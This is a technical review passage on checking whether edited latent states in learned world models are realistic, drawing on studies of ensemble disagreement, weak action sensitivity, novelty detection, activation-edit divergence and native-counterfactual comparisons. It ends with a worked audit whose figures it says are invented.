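One study compared three predictors with the same encoder and latent state in five simulated environments: two pendulums, a mass on a spring, a pair of bodies and a cart with a pole. Rollouts from a feedforward network and from a transformer moved closer together in every environment. The third predictor uses an update rule from mechanics that preserves the volume of any set of states, and its rollouts didn't merge. But preserving volume doesn't make a prediction correct, and at short horizons the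 other two predictors were more accurate in two of the five environments.

A contracting model can look stable while it removes edits. With L = 0.9, the error limit from the previous formula never exceeds ten times ε. But the distance between paired rollouts falls to at most 28% of its starting value after 12 steps and 0.5% after 50. If random edits of the same length fade as fast as the real edit, the fading probably reflects the model's general behaviour.

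### Biased Dreams: falling disagreement and growing error

Berger and colleagues measured how disagreement and physical error develop together. They trained recurrent state-space models on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah run, a hopper hop and a walker run. They trained with five different seeds on each task. Gaussian latents and categorical latents like those of DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 gave similar results.

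For each run, they collected 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting states and scored the states by how much five separately trained networks disagreed. They used the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. From each start, they ran ten new 50-step rollouts in which the policy chose the actions.

An extra decoder was trained to read the body's physical state from the latent. Physical error was the average absolute difference between the predicted body positions and the real ones, obtained by running the same actions in the simulator.

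The physical error grew in rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high but soon fell to the same level, so a researcher who saw only the disagreement would conclude that the rollout had recovered.

The extra decoder is unlikely to be the main cause of the growing error. In a comparison condition with the same decoder, the model received a real observation before each one-step prediction. Predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate, and the error from unfamiliar starts fell as observations arrived.

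Rollouts without observations also systematically overestimated the reward, whereas predictions with regular observations were accurate. Berger's group measured this by subtracting the simulator's reward from the model's for the same actions. They used the rollouts from all 1,000 random starts per run, so the overestimation was not limited to unfamiliar starts. If the predicted reward rises after an edit, the rise may come from this bias.

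The proposed explanation is an attractor, a region of latent space that draws rollouts in. For the best run on each task, Berger and colleagues projected the latents onto two dimensions and drew arrows showing the average movement at each point. Rollouts from unfamiliar starts bent towards the main flow, but an ensemble that directly predicted physical states became unstable from an unfamiliar start. Two-dimensional plots of a few rollouts can't establish an attractor, because states that look close may be far apart in the other dimensions. Berger and colleagues call these results "observations rather than definitive findings".

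The way the starts were chosen may also explain part of the fall in disagreement. The highest of many noisy scores are high partly by chance, so the next scores would tend to be lower even without an attractor. Choosing starts with one ensemble and tracking them with another would reduce this effect. Selecting for high disagreement also leaves out unfamiliar states on which the networks happened to agree. Neither problem affects the finding that physical error can grow while disagreement is low, because this also happened from familiar starts.

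An edited rollout that starts above the disagreement threshold should therefore remain suspect even after its score falls, until a comparison shows that it matches the simulator or the native counterfactual.

### When predictions barely respond to actions

Disagreement and distance can also look normal from the first step because the model responds too weakly to its input. Yu and colleagues, whose driving model reacted too little to steering near an obstacle, derived a condition under which a test is certain to miss the resulting error. It compares a recorded action with a different action at the same latent. Let d be the distance between the two actions, and suppose that for distances below r:

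- the correct next latent changes by at least m for each unit of d;
- the predicted next latent changes by at most L for each unit of d, with L smaller than m;
- the score changes by at most K for each unit of change in the predicted latent.

Let e₀ be the prediction error for the recorded action, and let the margin g be the gap between its score and the threshold. The new action moves the correct latent by at least md and the predicted one by at most Ld, so the prediction error is at least (m − L)d − e₀. The score rises by at most KLd. The test therefore accepts a prediction with an error above E whenever

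(E + e₀)/(m − L) < d ≤ min(r, g/(KL)).

If E = 1, e₀ = 0.1, m = 2, L = 0.5, K = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 2, the lower limit is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73. The upper limit is the smaller of 2 and 0.5/0.5, which is 1.0. At d = 0.9, the correct latent moves by at least 1.8 and the predicted one by at most 0.45. The error is at least 1.25, but the score rises by at most 0.45 and stays under the threshold.

If L were 1 instead of 0.5, the lower limit would be 1.1 and the upper limit 0.5, so no action would meet the condition. The test could still miss some errors, because the condition covers only misses that are certain.

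The condition applies to scores that depend on the action only through the predicted latent. Yu and colleagues also cover scores that take the action as a separate input, which can change even when the predicted latent doesn't. If such a score can change by up to 1 for each unit of d in addition to its response to the latent, the upper limit in the example drops to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, and the guaranteed misses disappear.

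The same algebra applies to edits when the action is fixed, d is the length of the edit, and the native counterfactual supplies the correct next latent. If the dynamics model responds too weakly to the edit, its next prediction looks normal because it reflects little of the change. Scoring the edited latent as well as the prediction adds a check that doesn't depend on the model's response.

To repair the model, Yu and colleagues added a training penalty that applied whenever the derivatives of the predicted next latent with respect to the action were too small overall. In the driving task, they applied it to the 30% of training transitions with the closest neighbours, where the data were dense enough to support a stronger response to the action. The penalty made training take about a fifth longer. They then repeated the random-driver test with each detector.

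| Task and score | Safe runs, ordinary model | Safe runs, repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, nearest neighbours | 60% | 80% |
| Simulated car, density model | 91% | 96% |
| Simulated car, ensemble disagreement | 38% | 44% |
| Real robot, nearest neighbours | 24% | 38% |
| Real robot, density model | 90% | 100% |
| Real robot, ensemble disagreement | 15% | 75% |

The simulation used 200 runs per row, so the small gain for disagreement could be chance. For single states, disagreement sometimes fell as the steering moved further from the recorded command, which is consistent with the networks sharing the same weak response. The large gain for disagreement on the robot comes from a different filter, one that looks several steps ahead. Yu and colleagues report 50 robot runs, but 15% and 75% of 50 aren't whole numbers, so the number of runs for that row is unclear.

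In the simulated block-pulling task, the repair lowered failures from 11.8% to 4.7% when the policy and the filter came from the same world model, although unfinished runs rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. Requiring an even stronger response raised failures to 12.8%. The penalty controls only the size of the response, not its direction, so a repaired model can respond strongly and still be wrong. Its errors are then easier to detect but not necessarily smaller.

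A researcher can measure how a finished world model responds to a changed action. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) changes the first action of a sequence and compares the predicted effect on the physical state with the real one. The score is 0 if the model's response is exact, 1 if it does not respond, and above 1 if its response is less accurate than no response. This test requires a simulator or another way to repeat the same situation. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) avoids repetition by adding known random disturbances to a robot's actions during recording, then comparing how the recorded and generated videos vary with them. The paper uses this to train models, but the comparison could also serve as a test.

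World models can also respond weakly to physical conditions such as friction. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) varied the floor's friction for a DreamerV3 walker and gave the model the first five observations under each setting. The walker's real reward fell from about 650 to 200 as the friction coefficient dropped from 0.5 to 0.1, but the imagined motion showed no clear change with friction. An edit meant to make the floor slippery could fail in such a model even if the edited latent is realistic, because the rollout may continue as if nothing had changed.

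### Filtering imagined rollouts by disagreement

Despite these problems, disagreement can help an agent learn from imagined experience. Liu and colleagues extended DreamerV3 with a reward for exploring where five small networks disagree and a filter that removes uncertain rollouts before the policy learns from them. The filter keeps a running mean and standard deviation of disagreement for each imagined step. It flags a state if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that step, and discards a rollout if at least 25% of its states are flagged.

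Over five seeds in a simulated highway task, the full method reached an average reward of 476 after 100,000 training steps, compared with 375 for DreamerV3. Exploration alone and filtering alone each beat DreamerV3. Separate statistics for each step worked better than pooled ones, which supports using step-specific thresholds for paired rollouts.

This is consistent with Berger's results, because a filter can improve learning on average even if it removes only some of the bad rollouts. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure whether the discarded rollouts were physically wrong. Their rule could miss the pattern Berger's group found. If disagreement is high for the first three steps of a 15-step rollout and then returns to normal, their rule flags only 20% of the states and keeps the rollout. For an edit, a high score in the first few steps should count for more than it does in the rollout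 average.

The method also depends on the networks continuing to make different predictions. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) reports that an attempt to prune imagined trajectories failed, partly because the ensemble's predictions became nearly identical. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned score function instead of disagreement to decide where to cut off a rollout, and treats the function's usefulness for this as a hypothesis to test.

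### Comparing imagination with real observations

A real observation can reveal errors that are invisible within the rollout. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use this to detect changes in an agent's environment. Their detector measures surprise, the KL divergence between the posterior state, which includes the new image, and the prior state, which doesn't. It treats an observation as normal if

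KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ q(z | h₀, x)],

where x is the image, h is the memory and h₀ is an empty memory. The left side is the surprise. The right side measures how much an image without memory improves on a prediction with neither. Suppose the three divergences are 1, 20 and 5 nats. The surprise of 1 is below 20 − 5 = 15, so the observation passes. If they are 18, 20 and 12, the surprise exceeds 8 and the detector raises an alarm.

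The rule needs no hand-set threshold, but unlike a conformal threshold, it doesn't guarantee a chosen false-alarm rate. Zollicoffer and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of at most 1% in every unchanged environment they tested. An earlier ensemble-based detector averaged 31% in Atari games and 28% in control tasks.

The surprise score detected some changes much better than others. When cars became invisible in the Atari game Freeway, its AUROC was at least 0.99 and the alarm came almost immediately. When the damping changed in a simulated four-legged robot, the AUROC was only 0.51 and the average delay was about 90 to 113 steps. A subtle error in the dynamics may therefore go undetected even with real observations.

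The detector can also flag a valid state that the agent rarely saw. In a grid world, an agent trained to cross from left to right had rarely seen the back of a door, and the detector treated that view as new. Training from both sides raised detection accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. An edit that turns the agent around could cause the same false alarm.

For an edited latent, the detector works only if the researcher has observations of the altered scene, from a simulator or from physically arranging it. If the edit moves the ball from 0.30 to 0.60, the next frame of the original recording still shows the ball near 0.35, so the surprise computed from that frame mostly measures the edit itself. Frames decoded from the edited rollout are also unsuitable because they contain the model's own mistakes.

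The new frames should also resemble the training images. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) found that surprise increased with sensor noise. A simulator with different lighting could also raise surprise, even if the edited latent is realistic.

The researcher should continue the rollout from the prior and use each posterior only to compute the surprise. Otherwise the real frames correct the latent, and the later scores no longer test the edit. A change in velocity may take several frames to show up. If the edit should have raised the velocity from 0.05 to 0.07 per step but the model kept the old speed, the ball is only 0.02 out of place after one step but 0.10 after five.

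## Deciding whether an edit is realistic enough

How realistic an edited latent needs to be depends on the conclusion a researcher wants to draw from it. Suppose adding a vector to a latent makes the predicted ball roll faster. It doesn't matter much that the edited latent is unusual if the researcher claims only that the vector can speed up the ball. But it matters a lot for the claim that the model ordinarily represents speed this way, because the unusual latent may have produced the right prediction through a computation the model never performs in normal use.

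### Why ordinary edits leave the data

Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge.

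Swapping coordinates between states in a set can produce states outside it unless the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. If the ball and its shadow always move together, for example, swapping the shadow coordinate between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives (1, −1), which never occurs even though each value is normal on its own. Among convex sets, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes contain every combination. The proof doesn't establish how many swaps in a given experiment will produce states outside the data, or how far outside those states will be.

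Grant and colleagues therefore tested three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, which describes it with a small number of learned features. The third swaps coordinates after a learned change of basis. They compared edited states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that points must travel to turn one cloud into another. For all three methods, the edited states were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states was. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid, but it does mean that researchers can't assume edited states are realistic.

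### Harmless and harmful divergence

In the simplest case of a harmless edit, a layer multiplies the latent h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v with Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the layer's output stays the same however far v moves the latent from the data. The same reasoning applies to any later computation that gives the same output with and without v. For a world model, that computation should be a whole rollout, because a vector that doesn't affect the next prediction may affect a later one.

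Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit with three hidden units as an example of harmful divergence, which they call "pernicious". Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the circuit predicts class A if the outputs add up to more than zero. Natural A inputs activate one of the first two units and never the third, while natural B inputs activate none.

Adding the average difference between A and B to the two B inputs changes their sums to 0.5 and 0.25, so the circuit predicts A for both. But for one input, the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates. Moving that edited latent to the nearest point between the natural A states turns off the third unit, and the circuit stops predicting A. A researcher who checked only the output would have been misled about how the circuit normally recognises A.

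An edit can also have a harmful effect that appears only in some situations. In an extended version of the circuit, the edited latent gives class A until a separate context value rises above 0.75, when the prediction switches to class C. With natural latents, the switch happens only above 1.25. Similarly, an edited ball might roll correctly across the open floor and then bounce wrongly.

Grant and colleagues propose a practical test:

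1. Find the natural latents closest to the edited one among those that already have the intended property.
2. Fit a flat surface to these neighbours and project the edited latent onto it.
3. Call the difference between the edited latent and its projection v.
4. Add v to natural latents from many situations and record the largest change in the output.
5. Treat v as harmless if that change stays below a chosen tolerance.

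The test is approximate because nobody can try every situation. In the ball example, step 4 should include some latents where the ball is near a wall, and the rollouts should be long enough to include a bounce.

### Training edits to stay close to natural states

Researchers can also reduce divergence while they fit the edit. For each intended result, Grant and colleagues average natural latents that already have the desired values. To give a ball at x = 0.30 a velocity of 0.07, they would average natural latents with that position and velocity. If ĥ is the edited latent and c is this average, the additional loss is

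½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this loss reduced divergence without making the edits less accurate.

In a synthetic task with ten classes, they applied the loss only to the part of the latent that carries the edited variables. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. They also fitted edits on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. The runs used three different training losses, though, so divergence may not be the only cause.

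The average of a set of latents can be unrealistic. Latents that show a block at every possible angle form a ring, and their average lies in its empty centre. As the paper acknowledges, a smaller divergence also doesn't rule out a hidden pathway like the third unit. If a researcher has trained an edit to be close to natural states, a low distance score is no longer independent evidence that the edit is realistic.

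### Comparing an edit with the native counterfactual

The strongest available check is to change the scene itself and have the model encode it. The researcher copies the simulator's state at the moment of the edit, changes only the requested quantity, and gives the model the resulting observation. The researcher then runs the model forward from both the newly encoded latent and the edited one, using the same actions, and compares the two predictions with what happens in the altered simulation under those actions.

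The comparison is informative only if the rollout from the native counterfactual is correct. If that rollout is correct and the one from the edited latent is wrong, the problem lies in the edit.

Velocity needs extra care in models that take images, because a single frame doesn't show it. The researcher can render a history in which the ball was rolling faster from the start, or compare the latents a few frames after the change. Liu and Chen's two-disc model avoids this problem because it receives positions and velocities as numbers.

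Their model's training was also unusual because half of the trajectories contained a sudden change in one velocity component, which gave it many examples of altered scenes. They trained other models only on ordinary trajectories and tested both kinds of model on changes to both velocity components of a disc. In the models trained only on ordinary trajectories, 88% of the native counterfactuals met all the criteria, compared with 96% in the models trained with sudden changes. So the reference can still work without special training, but a researcher has to check that it does.

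### Four-dimensional edits of colliding discs

To construct their edits, Liu and Chen subtracted the corresponding unaltered latents from 1,024 native counterfactuals. They used a singular value decomposition to find the directions that best describe these differences, then fitted a regression to set the coefficient for each direction, so a new edit doesn't require its own native counterfactual. Four was the smallest number of directions they tried that worked in at least two of three development models.

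They then fixed the procedure and tested it on three newly trained models. To pass, an edited rollout had to satisfy limits on five things:

- the error in the edited velocity;
- the error in derived quantities, such as the distance between the discs;
- the prediction error over 12 steps;
- changes to quantities that should have stayed the same;
- violations of the simulator's physics, such as overlapping discs.

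A model passed if at least 80% of its edits did so, both in scenes without a collision and in scenes with one.

| New model | Edits that passed, no collision | Edits that passed, collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three models passed both tests, which met the preregistered requirement. Random edits of the same length failed in all three models, and edits to the wrong disc or at the wrong time also failed to reproduce the result.

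The position edits show why these controls are necessary. Liu and Chen shifted a disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, and the intended edit met the rollout criteria in all three development models. However, random edits and the no-edit control also met the criteria.

Loose limits may explain this. In scenes without a collision, the limit on the edited coordinate is 0.389 in standardised units, which corresponds to a position error of 0.22 to 0.27. If the position test used the same limit, a disc that hadn't moved would count as correctly shifted by 0.20. For velocity, the limit corresponds to 0.14 to 0.16, which is larger than the two smaller edits (0.066 and 0.132) but not the largest (0.264). The comparison with unedited rollouts is therefore important for velocity too.

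A small distance to the native counterfactual isn't enough either. When Liu and Chen edited both velocity components, edits in models with extra training on such changes were further from the projected native change than edits in the other models (a relative distance of 0.77 compared with 0.63), but more of them passed (98% compared with 90%). Researchers should compare the rollouts as well as the latents.

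### What happens to the edit afterwards

In their follow-up, Chen and Liu traced how the edit spreads through the latent after it leaves its original four-dimensional subspace. They multiplied the four edit directions by the derivatives of each step of the unedited rollout, which gives a new four-dimensional subspace at every step. This subspace contained 87% to 97% of the squared difference between the edited and unedited latents after one step, and 88% to 98% after 12 steps. A monitor that checks only the original edit directions would therefore miss most of the edit's later effect.

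They also replaced the actual difference with this linear prediction and restarted the model. They scored the result on a scale where 0 means the restarted rollout is no closer to the native counterfactual rollout than an unedited rollout is, and 1 means it is as close as the original edited rollout. The median score ranged from 0.74 to 1.03 across the nine models that passed the preliminary checks. Seven of the ten models they trained passed the complete test, which included edits with the opposite sign, edits to the wrong disc and edits in another direction of the same subspace.

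An LSTM, a recurrent network with a different structure, gave similar results with six directions. Its edits came directly from native counterfactuals, so the experiment doesn't show that a researcher could construct such edits without a native counterfactual.

For perturbations a tenth as long as the full edit, derivatives ranked the effects on the future almost perfectly, but for the full edit, a linear prediction from the unedited latent had a median error of 19% to 116% of the actual change. A researcher who tests an edit at a small step size should therefore test it again at the size used in the experiment.

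All of this comes from a simple world with two discs, no random motion and no actions. Liu and Chen don't claim that four directions would be enough in a model trained on video.

### Matched interventions on actions

Vakalis applies the same idea to actions. The audit makes identical changes to the actions in the simulator and in the world model, then compares their effects five steps later. It has three stages:

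1. A linear probe has to recover the quantity of interest from latents of real observations.
2. Applied to real observations made after the changed actions, the probe has to detect the difference those actions made.
3. The probe then reads the model's imagined latents. The audit compares its error with the error from predicting no effect and with the probe's error on the real latents.

The order matters because a poor result in the third stage is weak evidence about the dynamics model if the probe can't detect the real effect. An audit of three TD-MPC2 models stopped for this reason and reached no conclusion about their predictions.

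The main experiment used three LeWorldModel runs on the simulated running task and focused on the runner's speed. Vakalis repeated the audit with PreJEPA and with a second task, in which a simulated finger spins a hinged object.

| Task and model | R², current quantity | R², real effect | R², imagined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, LeWorldModel (3 runs) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
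| Running, PreJEPA (5 runs) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Spinning, LeWorldModel (3 runs) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

In the LeWorldModel running experiment, the latent as a whole changed in nearly the right direction, but the part of the change that represented speed was nearly orthogonal to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

These two errors are enough to explain the very negative R². Suppose the real effects have a mean square of 1, and the predicted effects are uncorrelated with them and g times as large. The mean squared error is then 1 + g², while predicting no effect would give an error of 1, so R² is −g². For g between 1.7 and 2.6, this gives −2.9 to −6.8, close to the measured range.

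The other errors were less severe. PreJEPA made a different mistake by predicting almost no effect on speed. On the spinning task, one run did worse than predicting no effect, while the other two predicted part of the effect. Since runs of one architecture can differ this much, one trained model passing an audit doesn't mean another will. In all 11 models, the imagined effects were less accurate than the probe's readings from real latents.

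In the running experiment with LeWorldModel, the probe accounted for only 13% to 20% of the variation in the real effects. It may also be inaccurate on imagined latents, because Vakalis fitted it to encoded ones. The result therefore shows a failure in the information a linear probe can extract, and a nonlinear readout might recover more.

Average prediction error can hide this kind of failure. In a separate test on the running task, LeWorldModel's error on several physical quantities was less than half of TD-MPC2's, even though it predicted the effects of matched actions so poorly.

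Vakalis also tested which part of DreamerV3's state a probe should read. Of six candidates, only the posterior's centred logits (the raw scores behind the class probabilities, minus their average) passed in all four trained versions. The probabilities passed in two versions. The other four candidates, including the sampled code and the memory, passed in none.

Even 1,024 samples of the code were not enough to match the logits. So if a probe on one sampled code shows no change after an edit, the problem may be the probe. The test covers only the current state, so it doesn't show whether DreamerV3 predicts the effects of actions correctly.

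### A worked audit of one edit

The figures in this example are invented. A camera-based world model of the ball in the box has a 192-dimensional latent and makes deterministic predictions. With the ball at x = 0.30, a researcher moves the latent along a probe direction to raise the horizontal velocity from 0.05 to 0.07. The researcher proposes that the model uses this direction to predict how a faster ball moves and bounces. Before the test, the researcher decides that the predicted ball must stay within 0.02 of the simulated one for 20 steps.

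The preliminary checks succeed. A second probe, fitted on different recordings, reads velocity from real latents with a typical error of 0.002, which is small enough to detect a change of 0.02. For the native counterfactual, the researcher renders a history in which the ball rolls at 0.07 throughout. The model's rollout from the latent for that history stays within 0.01 of the simulator.

The reference set contains one latent from each of 99 held-out trajectories, taken just after a frame arrives, while the ball is away from the walls. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores. As a control, the researcher scores 100 random edits of the same length.

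| Score | Threshold | Before edit | After edit | Native counterfactual | Random edits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 231 | 187 | 268 | 194 | 97 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 1.30 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.96 | 81 |
| Flow, negative log density above average | 24 | 2 | 17 | 5 | 92 |
| Round-trip residual | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 9 |
| Ensemble disagreement, first step | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 74 |

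Four scores accept the edit and one, the Mahalanobis distance, rejects it. A majority vote would be a poor way to decide, because the scores don't provide equally strong evidence. The round-trip test rejects only 9 of the 100 random edits, hardly more than the 5% of normal latents it would reject anyway, so its acceptance is weak evidence that the edit is realistic. The edit's Mahalanobis distance is higher than all 99 reference scores, which gives a p-value of 1/100.

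The researcher therefore looks for the source of the high distance and finds that two directions in which normal latents hardly vary account for 71 of the 81 points the edit added to the score. Let v be the part of the edit along these two directions. Adding v to 500 natural latents with the ball on the open floor is harmless, since it changes the predicted next position by at most 0.001. But v does harm when the ball is about to hit a wall, where adding it to 500 latents changes the speed of the rebound by up to 0.02.

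The rollouts agree with this diagnosis.

| Predicted x at step | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, altered scene | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Native counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Edited latent | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Edited latent without v | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Unedited latent | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

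At step 1, the unedited rollout is also within 0.02 of the simulator, so we can't tell from that step whether the edit worked. By step 5, the unedited rollout is 0.10 away and the edited one is correct. None of the random edits comes within 0.02 at that step, and an edit of the same length along the direction for vertical velocity leaves x unchanged. So the effect on the open floor is specific to this edit.

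After the bounce, the edited ball returns at 0.05 per step instead of 0.07, and by step 20 it is 0.20 from the correct position. Both scores are below their thresholds at that point, because a ball rolling left at 0.05 per step is an ordinary state. Ensemble disagreement stays below its threshold throughout, and the Mahalanobis distance has been below its own since step 3.

Without v, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 197, the second probe still reads a velocity of 0.07, and the rollout stays within 0.02 of the simulator for all 20 steps. But the researcher chose this repair after seeing the failure, so it needs a test on new data. On 60 new trajectories with initial velocities between 0.04 and 0.06, the repaired edit meets the criterion in 57.

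The original edit supports only the claim that adding this vector makes the model predict a faster ball until the ball reaches a wall. The repaired edit supports the somewhat broader claim that it usually raises the predicted speed by 0.02 through one bounce, for balls that start at speeds of 0.04 to 0.06. The audit doesn't cover much faster balls or later bounces.

It also doesn't show that the model normally represents speed along this one direction. The difference between the native counterfactual and the unedited latent has a cosine of 0.6 with the repaired edit, so only 36% of its squared length lies along the edit. Some of the rest may reflect the ball's different history, but some may be part of how the model represents speed.
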